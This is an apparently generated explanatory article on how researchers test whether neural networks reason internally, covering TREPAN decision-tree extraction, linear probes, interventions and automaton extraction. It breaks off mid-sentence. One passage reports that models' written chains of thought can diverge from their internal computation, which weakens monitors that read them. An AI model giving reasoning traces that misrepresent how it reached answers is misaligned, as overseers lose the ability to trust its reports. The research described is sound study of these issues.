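# Testing neural networks for internal reasoning: rule extraction, linear probes and knowledge probing

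## What it would mean for a network to reason internally

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some networks answer questions that people answer by reasoning, such as logic puzzles, word problems and questions that join two facts. A correct answer does not show how the network reached it. The network may have worked out an intermediate conclusion and used it to reach the answer. Or it may have seen nearly the same question in training, or relied on an accidental feature of the wording. Since the 1990s researchers have built tests to tell these cases apart. Some tests use only the network's answers, some examine the numbers inside it while it runs, and some start from the facts it has stored.

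### Weights, layers and hidden states

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple non-linear function, often one that sets every negative number to zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The last layer's numbers give the answer. A *hidden state* is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes an input.

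The weights store what the network learned and stay the same from one question to the next. Hidden states exist only while the network processes a particular input, so a conclusion it draws from that input has to appear in them if it appears anywhere. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

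### Transformers and written reasoning

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which keep a separate hidden state for each token in the text. Each hidden state starts as a list of numbers that represents only that token.

Every layer then does two things. *Attention* brings in information from other tokens: the layer computes how much weight one token should give to each of the others and copies across a mixture in those proportions. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's hidden state separately. Neither part overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to a running hidden state, which Barez and colleagues write, leaving out a rescaling step, as

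$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum after attention but before the MLP. Later layers can use what an early layer adds unless one of them cancels it, so the hidden state can store an intermediate conclusion. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

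A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it produces a token. Writing lets it take more steps, because each token becomes input for the next. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes out before its final answer. *Latent reasoning* is working out intermediate conclusions inside the network without writing them down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts how chains of thought began as a prompting trick that raised scores on reasoning tasks and later became part of training. In prominent published training recipes, the reward depends mainly on whether the final answer is right, and hardly at all on whether the written steps lead to it.

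### One question, two networks

To answer the question "If A then B. If B then C. A. Is C true?", most people would first establish B, then C. A test needs the question to vary, and including or omitting each of the three premises gives eight versions. C follows only in the complete version. B follows in that version and in the one that lacks only "If B then C".

Imagine two networks that answer all eight versions correctly, so that someone who sees only the questions and answers can't tell them apart. The table network stores eight answers and returns the one that matches the question. The deriving network combines A with "If A then B", records B in a hidden state, and then combines B with "If B then C".

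More questions of the same kind would not help. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks of noisy units, one with loops and one a simple chain. For any given input, both have exactly the same probability of producing each output at the moment of response. One interior unit behaves differently in the two networks a step earlier, but an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at the moment of response gets no evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run.

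In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a deriving network by setting the weights of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, by hand. The first layer sorts the text into facts and rules. Each later layer performs one step of deduction, marking as true whatever follows directly from what earlier layers have marked. The network solved every if-then puzzle of this kind that needed at most ten steps.

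The weakness of tables is their size. If A, B and C can be any three different letters of the alphabet, the eight versions become 124,800 questions. Adding a fourth letter and a third rule raises the number to 5,740,800, but the procedure "if the first half of a rule holds, mark the second half as true, and repeat" stays the same length. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same comparison for multiplication. A table of 100 by 100 products takes about 70,000 bits. The school method handles numbers of any length with only the 10 by 10 table and some rules for carrying, which take about 800 bits together. A complete table is therefore an unlikely explanation for success on a large and varied set of questions. A partial table combined with shortcuts is much more likely, and it can pass a test that samples the questions narrowly.

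In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that internal processing matters even when the answers agree. Two systems could behave identically, and would still do so if asked different questions, yet only one might be intelligent because of how it processes information. His best-known example is a machine that looks up its side of a conversation in an enormous stored list. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Tests on networks can proceed without settling this dispute, because whether a network derives B is a factual question about its hidden states, whatever "intelligent" means.

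Block also warned against the opposite mistake. If Martians behaved like us but thought by quite different mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The same applies to networks that reason differently from people. *A Implies B* (2024) traced how three mid-sized open models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Gemma-2, solve small puzzles made of rules and facts. The important attention heads did little until the question arrived. Then some located the rule whose conclusion is the queried letter, others moved that information to where the answer starts, others picked out the relevant facts, and a last group chose the answer. The models work in steps, but backward from the question, so a test for conclusions drawn while they read the premises would miss this process.

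### Four claims

"The network reasons" can mean at least four things. In rising strength, and applied to the example, they are:

1. **The answers fit a rule.** The network answers yes exactly when C follows from the premises.
2. **The intermediate conclusion is decodable.** A *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states without changing the network, can predict whether B holds better than a stated baseline.
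3. **The network uses it.** Changing the part of the hidden state that carries B changes the answer about C.
4. **The network carries out the rule step by step, on new cases too.** It derives B and then C from B, including for letters and combinations it never met in training.

The first claim is true of the table network, which needs no B. Even that claim covers only the questions the network was asked. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT on their puzzles instead of setting its weights, it scored between 95% and 100% on new puzzles generated in the same way. They then tested networks on puzzles generated differently. One method picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed; the other decided first what should be true and then picked facts and rules to match. Networks trained on one kind and tested on the other scored as low as 53% to 57% at some depths of reasoning,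 where guessing would score 50%. Both kinds of puzzle used the same rules of logic, but the networks had learned statistical cues. The simplest cue is that a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "true".

Decodability uses evidence from inside the network, but it is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a hidden state merely records the premises: one number is 1 when A is present, and another is 1 when "If A then B" is present. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, can add these two and report B whenever the total exceeds 1.5. It will be right on all eight versions, even though the probe made the deduction and the network derived nothing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains more generally that a good probe score shows that hidden states correlate with a property, but not whether the network uses that property to make its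 predictions.

To show that a network uses B, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change a hidden state while the network runs and see whether the output changes. Philosophers of language arrived at a similar idea. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences, which a speaker could understand through a hundred separate entries or through twenty word meanings. Either speaker would understand the same sentences, but the one with word meanings would use a single piece of knowledge to understand every sentence that contains a given name. Likewise, if a network uses B, one internal state should affect all the answers that depend on B. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of this causal kind. Martin Davies, who defined it in 1990, denied that neural networks could acquire it.

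A successful intervention does not establish the full rule a network follows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with models that refuse harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. An intervention on the layer that changes the refusal rate shows that the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

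*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which an intermediate result was readable before it had much effect on the answer. The researchers trained a small transformer, with 8 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", together with many of the combinations, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Michelle is the *bridge entity*, the unnamed middle item that links the two facts. After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training items right but at most 9.2% of the held-back combinations. The bridge entity was already readable from a hidden state in a middle layer, but replacing that hidden state had very little effect on the answer. Accuracy on the held-back combinations came close to 100% only after about fifty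 times as much training, and over the same period the effect of the replacement grew strong. Even after two million steps, the network still failed to combine facts that it had seen only individually.

Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*, but it does not necessarily mark the moment when a network starts to reason. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same weights across layers. It found that networks before and after the jump follow the same path on familiar data, and that a network can make the jump without acquiring a general procedure.

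*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with six levels that range from "some decoder does better than a predictor without access to the hidden state" to an account that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. It cautions that meeting a higher level does not always imply meeting the lower ones, and the same is true of the four claims. For example, a network could use B in a form that a linear probe cannot read, so a failed probe does not rule out use.

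### Three kinds of test

*Rule extraction* works mainly from a network's outputs. A program such as TREPAN (1995) runs a trained network on many inputs and builds a model, such as a decision tree, that imitates its outputs. This tests the claim that the outputs fit a rule, and it puts the rule in a form that people can inspect.

*Linear probes*, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2016, test whether an intermediate conclusion can be decoded from a network's hidden states. To show that the network uses the conclusion, researchers also have to intervene on the network.

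*Knowledge probing* tests a network on facts it stored in its weights during training, not on premises given in the question. LAMA, a test set from 2019, tests single facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences. Later tests check whether a model's answers are consistent and whether it can combine facts. Passing these later tests is again evidence that the answers fit a rule. Combinations that never occurred in training also provide the new cases that the strongest claim requires.

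### Why the answer matters

One reason is that the distinction helps predict how a network will handle new questions. The table network cannot answer a question outside its table, while a network that carries out the rule should be able to. Researchers can partly distinguish the two by altering familiar questions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) changed the numbers in mathematics problems and counted how often models still gave the old answer. They did so in roughly 30% of cases when they wrote no new reasoning, and less often when they could write it. The paper concludes that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute. The repeated old answers are good evidence of memory, but the other cases are weaker evidence of reasoning, since a model can avoid the old answer and still get the new one wrong.

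The other reason is whether people can trust what models write. People who monitor AI systems often read the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that hidden states often carry a decisive part of the computation before the text reveals it. Puduppully and colleagues tested written derivations on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of those derivations had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

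In another experiment, models were trained on solutions that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote a valid derivation, yet they answered 82% of problems in the familiar range correctly. An invalid derivation therefore doesn't prove that a model computed nothing useful internally. But the success came mostly from short problems. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and only about 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%.

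## Extracting a decision tree from a trained network: TREPAN

Researchers first tried to get rules out of neural networks by reading the weights. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) traces the idea to the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant extracted if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system built on it could explain its conclusions.

For a very small network this can be exact. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a single unit with five true-or-false inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are true, subtracts 9, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. Three rules describe it completely:

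- yes if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are true;
- yes if inputs 1 and 2 are true and input 5 is false;
- yes if inputs 1 and 3 are true and input 5 is false.

In a network with a hidden layer, the same procedure gives rules for each hidden unit in terms of the inputs, and rules for the output in terms of the hidden units. If accurate and readable, these rules would describe the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

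Earlier rule-extraction methods searched for combinations of inputs that would activate a unit. A rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, which is more than 14 million for fifteen inputs. Researchers limited the search by capping the length of the rules, which could exclude the correct ones. They also had to assume that every hidden unit is either on or off, although units in trained networks often take values in between. Because every hidden unit needed its own rules, a larger network produced a larger rule set even when the function it computed was no more complicated. Craven lists several studies from 1988 to 1995 in which the resulting descriptions were too long to understand.

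*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted the existing methods by how they treat the network, and the field still uses its terms. *Decompositional* methods extract rules from individual units and then combine them. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. *Eclectic* methods mix the two. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 132 extraction methods and found that nearly half were pedagogical. Pedagogical methods are practical because they work on any classifier, whatever its internal structure.

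### How TREPAN builds a tree

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks". Craven and Shavlik proposed it in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It ignores the network's weights and treats extraction as a learning problem, with the trained network as the thing to learn. It produces a *decision tree*, a flowchart of questions about the input. Each answer leads to another question or to a *leaf*, which holds a prediction.

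TREPAN first runs the network on the network's training examples and replaces the true labels with the network's outputs. If the network misclassifies a patient, the tree should too. The network then acts as an *oracle*, labeling any input TREPAN generates.

Ordinary tree learning has very little data for choosing questions near the bottom of a tree, because every question divides the examples between two branches. One data set in the 1995 experiments had 435 examples, so four even splits would leave only about 27 at each node. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating enough inputs to bring each node to at least 1,000 before it chooses a question there.

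An input generated for a node must satisfy the tests on the path from the top of the tree to that node. Within those constraints, TREPAN picks a random value for each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. Craven gives an example with two features, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false feature that is true half the time. To reach the node, an input needs a number above 0.4, and either the number must be below 0.6 or the second feature must be true, or both. Given a number above 0.4, the probabilities of these two conditions are 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN chooses between enforcing the first and the second with odds of 2 to 3. If it enforces the second, it then draws the number from anywhere between 0.4 and 1, for example 0.65.

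The program also has to decide which part of the tree to extend next. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the tree gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct. TREPAN scores each unfinished node n by

$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node. The product is the share of all inputs on which tree and network disagree because of that node. Suppose 60% of inputs reach one node and the tree matches the network on 95% of them. Its score is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Another node receives only 20% of inputs but matches the network on just 70%, which gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. TREPAN expands the less visited node, because a perfect fix there would remove twice as many disagreements.

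### Questions of the form "at least m of these n"

Ordinary decision trees ask about one feature at a time. TREPAN can also use an *m-of-n rule*, a condition that holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} means

$$(a \land \lnot b) \lor (a \land c) \lor (\lnot b \land c)$$

or in words: a is true and b is false, or a and c are both true, or b is false and c is true. A tree that asks about a, b and c separately needs five questions to express this condition. The saving grows quickly with the length of the list, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252 separate combinations.

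Rules of this form suit neural networks because a unit works in a similar way, adding up its weighted inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. The three rules for the five-input unit above can be combined into one, which requires input 1 to be true and at least two of these conditions to hold: input 2 is true, input 3 is true, and input 5 is false.

There are far too many m-of-n rules to try them all, so TREPAN builds them up greedily. It begins with the best question about a single feature, as measured by *gain ratio*. This measure starts from the uncertainty about the network's output at the node. If a share p of the inputs there get the output "yes", the uncertainty in bits is

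$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With 500 inputs labelled "yes" and 500 labelled "no", the uncertainty about an input's label is 1 bit. A question that splits them into two groups of 500, one with 450 "yes" inputs and the other with 50, lowers the average uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. The gain ratio divides this gain by the uncertainty about which branch an input takes, which is 1 bit here.

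TREPAN then tries to improve the rule by adding a condition to the list. It can leave m unchanged, which makes the rule easier to satisfy, or raise m by one, which makes it harder. Starting from a alone, it could reach the example through 2-of-{a, not b}. The search can miss the best rule if it starts from the wrong condition. "Is a true?" and "Is a false?" divide the inputs identically, so there is no basis for choosing between them as the starting point, but a search that starts from "a" cannot reach a rule that needs "not a". The 1996 version therefore keeps two candidate rules at a time.

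TREPAN has two rules for when to stop growing the tree. First, it makes a node a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same output for nearly all inputs that reach that node. In the experiments, this meant less than a 5% chance that the most common output covered under 95% of those inputs. By the formula in Craven, 52 inputs are enough if they all get the same output. Second, TREPAN limits the number of questions in the whole tree, and users can set this limit according to how large a tree they are willing to read.

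### What the experiments found

Craven and Shavlik trained networks with at most one hidden layer on four tasks: identifying patients with heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and inferring the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. Trees could have at most 15 questions. For comparison, they also trained two ordinary tree-learning programs directly on the data: C4.5, a standard program of the time, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n rules. All figures are percentages of test examples, which were not used in training.

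| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6 | 83.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

On every task, the extracted trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, although their advantage over those trees was not statistically significant for promoters. The extracted trees were also small. For protein coding, C4.5's trees had 155 questions on average and TREPAN's had 10, though some of TREPAN's questions contained several conditions. So the networks had learned regularities that the ordinary tree-learning programs missed, and a small tree could capture much of what the networks had learned.

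Craven later allowed up to 31 questions and added harder tasks. For a telephone company's fault-diagnosis task, TREPAN imitated sets of twenty networks working together, with an average of 10,839 parameters per set, and reached 89.3% fidelity. TREPAN did not always beat ordinary tree learning. On the task of predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, an improved ID2-of-3 scored 85.3% and TREPAN 83.9%. Fidelity on that task kept rising as the trees grew, so a tree small enough to follow matched the network less closely.

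### Fidelity against accuracy

In the promoter task, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). There are only two possible labels, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the published averages therefore imply that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's errors, compared with about 90% for heart disease. Errors are especially informative here because a tree that is good at the task would match a good network on most inputs anyway. The 85.7% fidelity is much less impressive than it looks, since two unrelated classifiers with the promoter accuracies, making their errors independently, would agree about 81% of the time.

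Zhou argues that the field had confused two aims, producing a readable and accurate classifier and understanding the network. When the network gets an input wrong, the extracted rules cannot be both accurate and faithful to the network on that input. Someone who wants a classifier should prefer rules that correct the error and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should prefer rules that copy the error and ignore accuracy. Rules that outperform the network are a bad sign for understanding it, because they describe something other than the network. Only the aim of understanding the network matters when testing whether it reasons.

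### Which inputs count

Fidelity always depends on a choice of inputs. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, make this explicit by defining it relative to a distribution D:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(h,t) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) = t(x)\,]$$

Here h is the extracted tree, t is the network, and x is an input drawn from D. The same tree and network can score high under one distribution and low under another.

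Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real test examples, but TREPAN builds the tree partly from generated examples. Because it draws each feature's value separately, it can produce combinations that never occur in the real data. Suppose two features are each true half the time and always have the same value in the real data. They will differ in half of the generated inputs. The network returns a label for these inputs, but nothing in its training determined what that label should be, and TREPAN uses some of the tree's few splits to match it.

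Craven tested how much the generated inputs matter by removing parts of the program. Without generated inputs, fidelity was worse on three of the six tasks. On the telephone task, however, the trees were considerably better without them, because many features of that data depend on one another and TREPAN had drawn each one independently. When TREPAN ignored the training distribution and picked feature values uniformly at random, fidelity fell on three tasks, most of all on the telephone task. The 1996 version tries to capture some of the dependencies by re-estimating the distributions at lower nodes, but this made almost no difference on any of the tasks.

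An average can also hide where the disagreements are. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) studied simple models that imitate a network near one input, and scored them by how much they improved on a constant prediction. The average score was 0.74, but it was only 0.26 in the zone closest to the input, which was the lowest of any zone and the one the models were meant to explain. That zone contained just 4.3% of the test points, while the outermost zone, where the score was 0.79, contained 78.3%.

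Disagreements between the tree and the network are sometimes less serious than they look. One network in Craven controlled lifts in a simulated building and chose whether to stop at a floor or continue. A tree with only four questions made the same choice about 90% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements came when the network rated the two actions as almost equally good.

### Why the tree cannot reveal the steps

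Even perfect fidelity on every possible input would not show whether a network looks up its answers or derives them. In the A-B-C example, the table network and the deriving network give the same outputs, so TREPAN builds the same tree for both if it uses the same random draws. If each premise is present in half of the generated questions, that tree has a single test, 3-of-{A, "If A then B", "If B then C"}, and 100% fidelity to both networks.

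The search can even produce a question that tests for B. If it starts from A, it may next try 2-of-{A, "If A then B"}, which holds exactly when B follows from the premises. But TREPAN itself combines the two premises, and it would do the same for the table network. So a question in an extracted tree that corresponds to an intermediate conclusion is no evidence that the network represents that conclusion.

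Any method that uses only outputs must give the same result for two networks whose outputs are always the same, so better queries or a different kind of rule would not reveal how a network reaches its outputs. Exact conversion, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports for ensembles of decision trees, would not reveal this either, because the same function can be computed in different ways. Similarly, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one, found that two models can make matching predictions and still differ in how much each part of the input contributes to them.

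A low score is just as hard to interpret. It shows that TREPAN found no tree within the size limit that matches the network, but the network may still follow a rule. For example, suppose a network reports whether an odd number of its ten inputs are true. A simple procedure can do this by starting with the answer "no" and switching it at each true input, but a tree that asks about one input at a time needs 1,023 questions.

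A faithful tree supports the weakest of the four claims, that the network's answers fit a rule, for inputs like those in the test. A tree can also provide evidence against reasoning. If a short tree based only on statistical cues, like those that BERT picked up from logic puzzles, closely matched a network's answers, including its errors, that would be good evidence that the network's success depended on those cues. Ozaki and colleagues use trees similarly, to show which occupations BERT-family language models associate with one gender.

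Defenders of TREPAN can reply that it was never meant to find internal steps. Craven and Shavlik define the target as the function that the network represents, and they count it as an advantage that the program needs no knowledge of the network's structure. Judged by that aim, the 1995 results are a success. But Craven and Shavlik also argue that people who are to trust a system "must understand how it arrives at its decisions", and a description of the function does not provide that understanding. As future work, Craven suggests inspecting the trained model for higher-level features that TREPAN could use in its questions. A tree built from such features would contain some information about the inside of the network.

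### Later versions and comparisons

Most successors to TREPAN still treat the network as a black box but change the sampling or the tree. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes one version that uses TREPAN's samples to grow an ordinary tree with single-feature questions, another that allows conditions to be partly true, and a third that removes unimportant inputs from the network before extraction. ANN-DT and DecText, which *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists beside TREPAN, also build trees from a network's outputs and can be used on other black-box models. *X-TREPAN* (2015) extends the method to networks that predict a number instead of a category. The original could handle these networks only by first converting the numbers into categories.

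Ozaki and colleagues added a guarantee of fidelity. Their program, TREPAC, calculates how many inputs it must label for the tree's fidelity to exceed a chosen level with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample. It also assumes that some tree of the permitted kind matches the model exactly, and there is usually no way to check this for a large language model. The researchers reduce the difficulty by having the tree imitate only a narrow part of the model's behaviour.

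TREPAN's basic method is still in use. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) fits a shallow tree to the outputs of a network that classifies the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. As in TREPAN, the labels come from the network, so any disagreement is an error in the rules. Tree size remains a problem. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted ordinary trees to the behaviour of networks around single inputs and found that the trees did not stay faithful as the networks became more complex. Each question in such a tree makes a straight cut along one feature, and the tree needs many of them to follow a curved boundary.

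Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared TREPAN with five other extractors on eight data sets. For networks with two hidden layers, TREPAN's average fidelity ranged from 41% on a yeast protein task to 99% on a mushroom task. C4.5-PANE, another tree-based extractor, scored between 79% and 100%. These rankings call for caution because, by the paper's own description, the extractors learned from the test data, and an ordinary decision tree reached exactly 100% fidelity on all eight sets. A large enough tree can do that by memorising the network's output for each example, so the score doesn't measure its fidelity on new examples. The paper also reports about 1,500 rules for TREPAN on every data set, with almost the same spread each time, which is suspicious because the data sets differ greatly in difficulty.

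For a long time, researchers estimated how well people could understand the trees by measuring the trees' size. Craven and Shavlik used the number of questions and conditions as a proxy for readability. Later studies asked users directly. Kopanja and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment on if-then rules and a 2023 questionnaire that Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo tested on six groups of participants, who judged explanations of deep networks that included decision trees. They also report a 2018 study by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, in which short if-then rules helped people predict a model's output on new inputs more precisely and with less effort. Prediction is a fair test of whether someone has understood the network's function, but a person could pass it equally well for the table network and the deriving network.

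## Extracting automata and rules from recurrent networks and transformers

TREPAN's trees test a fixed list of features, but a sentence or a string of symbols can have any length. A tree could test whether the third symbol is a 1, but it would need another test for each further position and would have none for positions beyond the longest string its builder planned for. If the task is to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, each further position also roughly doubles the size of the tree.

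A *finite automaton* avoids this problem. It reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Its definition lists the states, the symbols, the starting state, the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and the states in which it accepts the string. Two states are enough to recognise strings with an odd number of 1s:

| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
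|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 1011, the automaton moves to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it accepts the string. The same table works for a string of a million symbols.

A *recurrent network* also reads one symbol at a time. It computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the current symbol, using the same weights at every step. The hidden state is a list of dozens or hundreds of numbers, so the problem is to find out whether the possible lists fall into a few groups that behave like the states of an automaton.

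Early methods divided up the possible hidden states in advance. In 1996 Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles proposed cutting the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. A hidden state of 50 numbers, with two intervals each, has 2⁵⁰ regions, which is more than a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method on their own networks. After 1,000 seconds the method had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

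### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues instead used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether the network accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network and, if not, requests a *counterexample*, a string on which they differ.

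L\* assigns two strings to the same state unless it finds a continuation that makes the network accept one and reject the other. For a network that has learned the odd-number task, L\* first tries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the first two and accepts the third, so 0 can share a state with the empty string, but 1 needs a new one. L\* then tries 10, which the network accepts, and 11, which it rejects, so 0 leaves the second state unchanged and 1 leads back to the start. After these five membership queries, L\* can propose the two-state automaton above. If a proposal is wrong, the counterexample supplies a continuation that separates strings L\* had grouped together.

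Membership queries are easy, since the program only has to run the network. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate them with a second, rougher automaton built from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and treat each region as one state. The program then explores the two automata side by side, beginning with the shortest strings, until it meets one of two conflicts:

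- The network and the proposed automaton disagree about a string. The program returns that string to L\* as a counterexample.
- Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation should then separate them, so the program adds it to both strings and runs the network. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, the program has a counterexample. If not, the region is too coarse, and the program splits it by fitting a small classifier to the hidden states.

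The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is genuine, because the program has run it through the network. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

### Mistakes in networks that looked perfect

The method worked well on simple languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered exactly the language the network was meant to learn.

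The program also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Testing randomly chosen strings for 400 seconds revealed no errors. The program never found a good automaton for this network. The last one it completed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

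Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets and made no mistakes on about 44,600 training strings. L\* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample, up to a depth of eight, while random sampling reached a depth of only two. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

An automaton that matches a recurrent network's answers also identifies distinctions that the network stores and uses. The network's later behavior depends on earlier input only through its current hidden state. If it treats the same continuation differently after two strings, its hidden states after those strings must differ, and the difference must affect its answer. The automaton does not show how the network stores these distinctions. To determine whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, for example, the network could keep one number that tracks this, or it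 could keep a record of the whole string and count the 1s at the end.

### Automata from transformers

Transformers do not pass one hidden state from symbol to symbol, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the method to use the last hidden state before the output. They trained one-layer transformers, with hidden states of 16 numbers, to name an automaton's state after every symbol. They trained them on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. The adapted method recovered the correct automaton in all three runs for five of the seven languages.

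On the odd-number task, the program extracted the correct two-state automaton in two of three runs, even though the transformers had not learned the task. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of the test strings they predicted the correct state only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison starts with short strings and stops once the two automata agree, which can happen quickly when there are only two states. The evidence for the extracted automaton therefore came from short strings, although the automaton covers strings of any length.

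Extraction can also show what a network learned instead of the intended rule. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on valid strings. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the training data therefore contained no 0s. The extracted automata lacked the state for invalid strings and matched the transformers at every position of the test strings. A network that has learned the wrong language can still get a perfect result on a common score that ignores everything after the first forbidden symbol.

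Even a correct automaton would not describe the steps a transformer takes. The automaton reaches its hundredth state through a hundred updates in order, whereas a one-layer transformer computes its hundredth answer from the whole string at once. The automaton is therefore evidence only that the answers fit a rule.

### Replacing the internal check with random samples

Finite automata can't handle brackets nested to unlimited depth, because they need more states for each new level. *Tree automata* can, because they read the nested structure instead of going from left to right. In the tree encoding for brackets, each opening bracket has two branches, one to the contents of the pair and one to the matching closing bracket. Whatever follows the pair branches from the closing bracket. The automaton starts at the leaves and computes each node's state from the states of the nodes below it, so it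 can reuse the same few states at every depth.

In 2021 Benoît Barbot and colleagues extracted such descriptions from recurrent networks, using a search through the hidden states for the equivalence check. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replaced this search with random sampling. Their program needs only yes-or-no answers, so it also works on transformers. For the i-th equivalence query it draws

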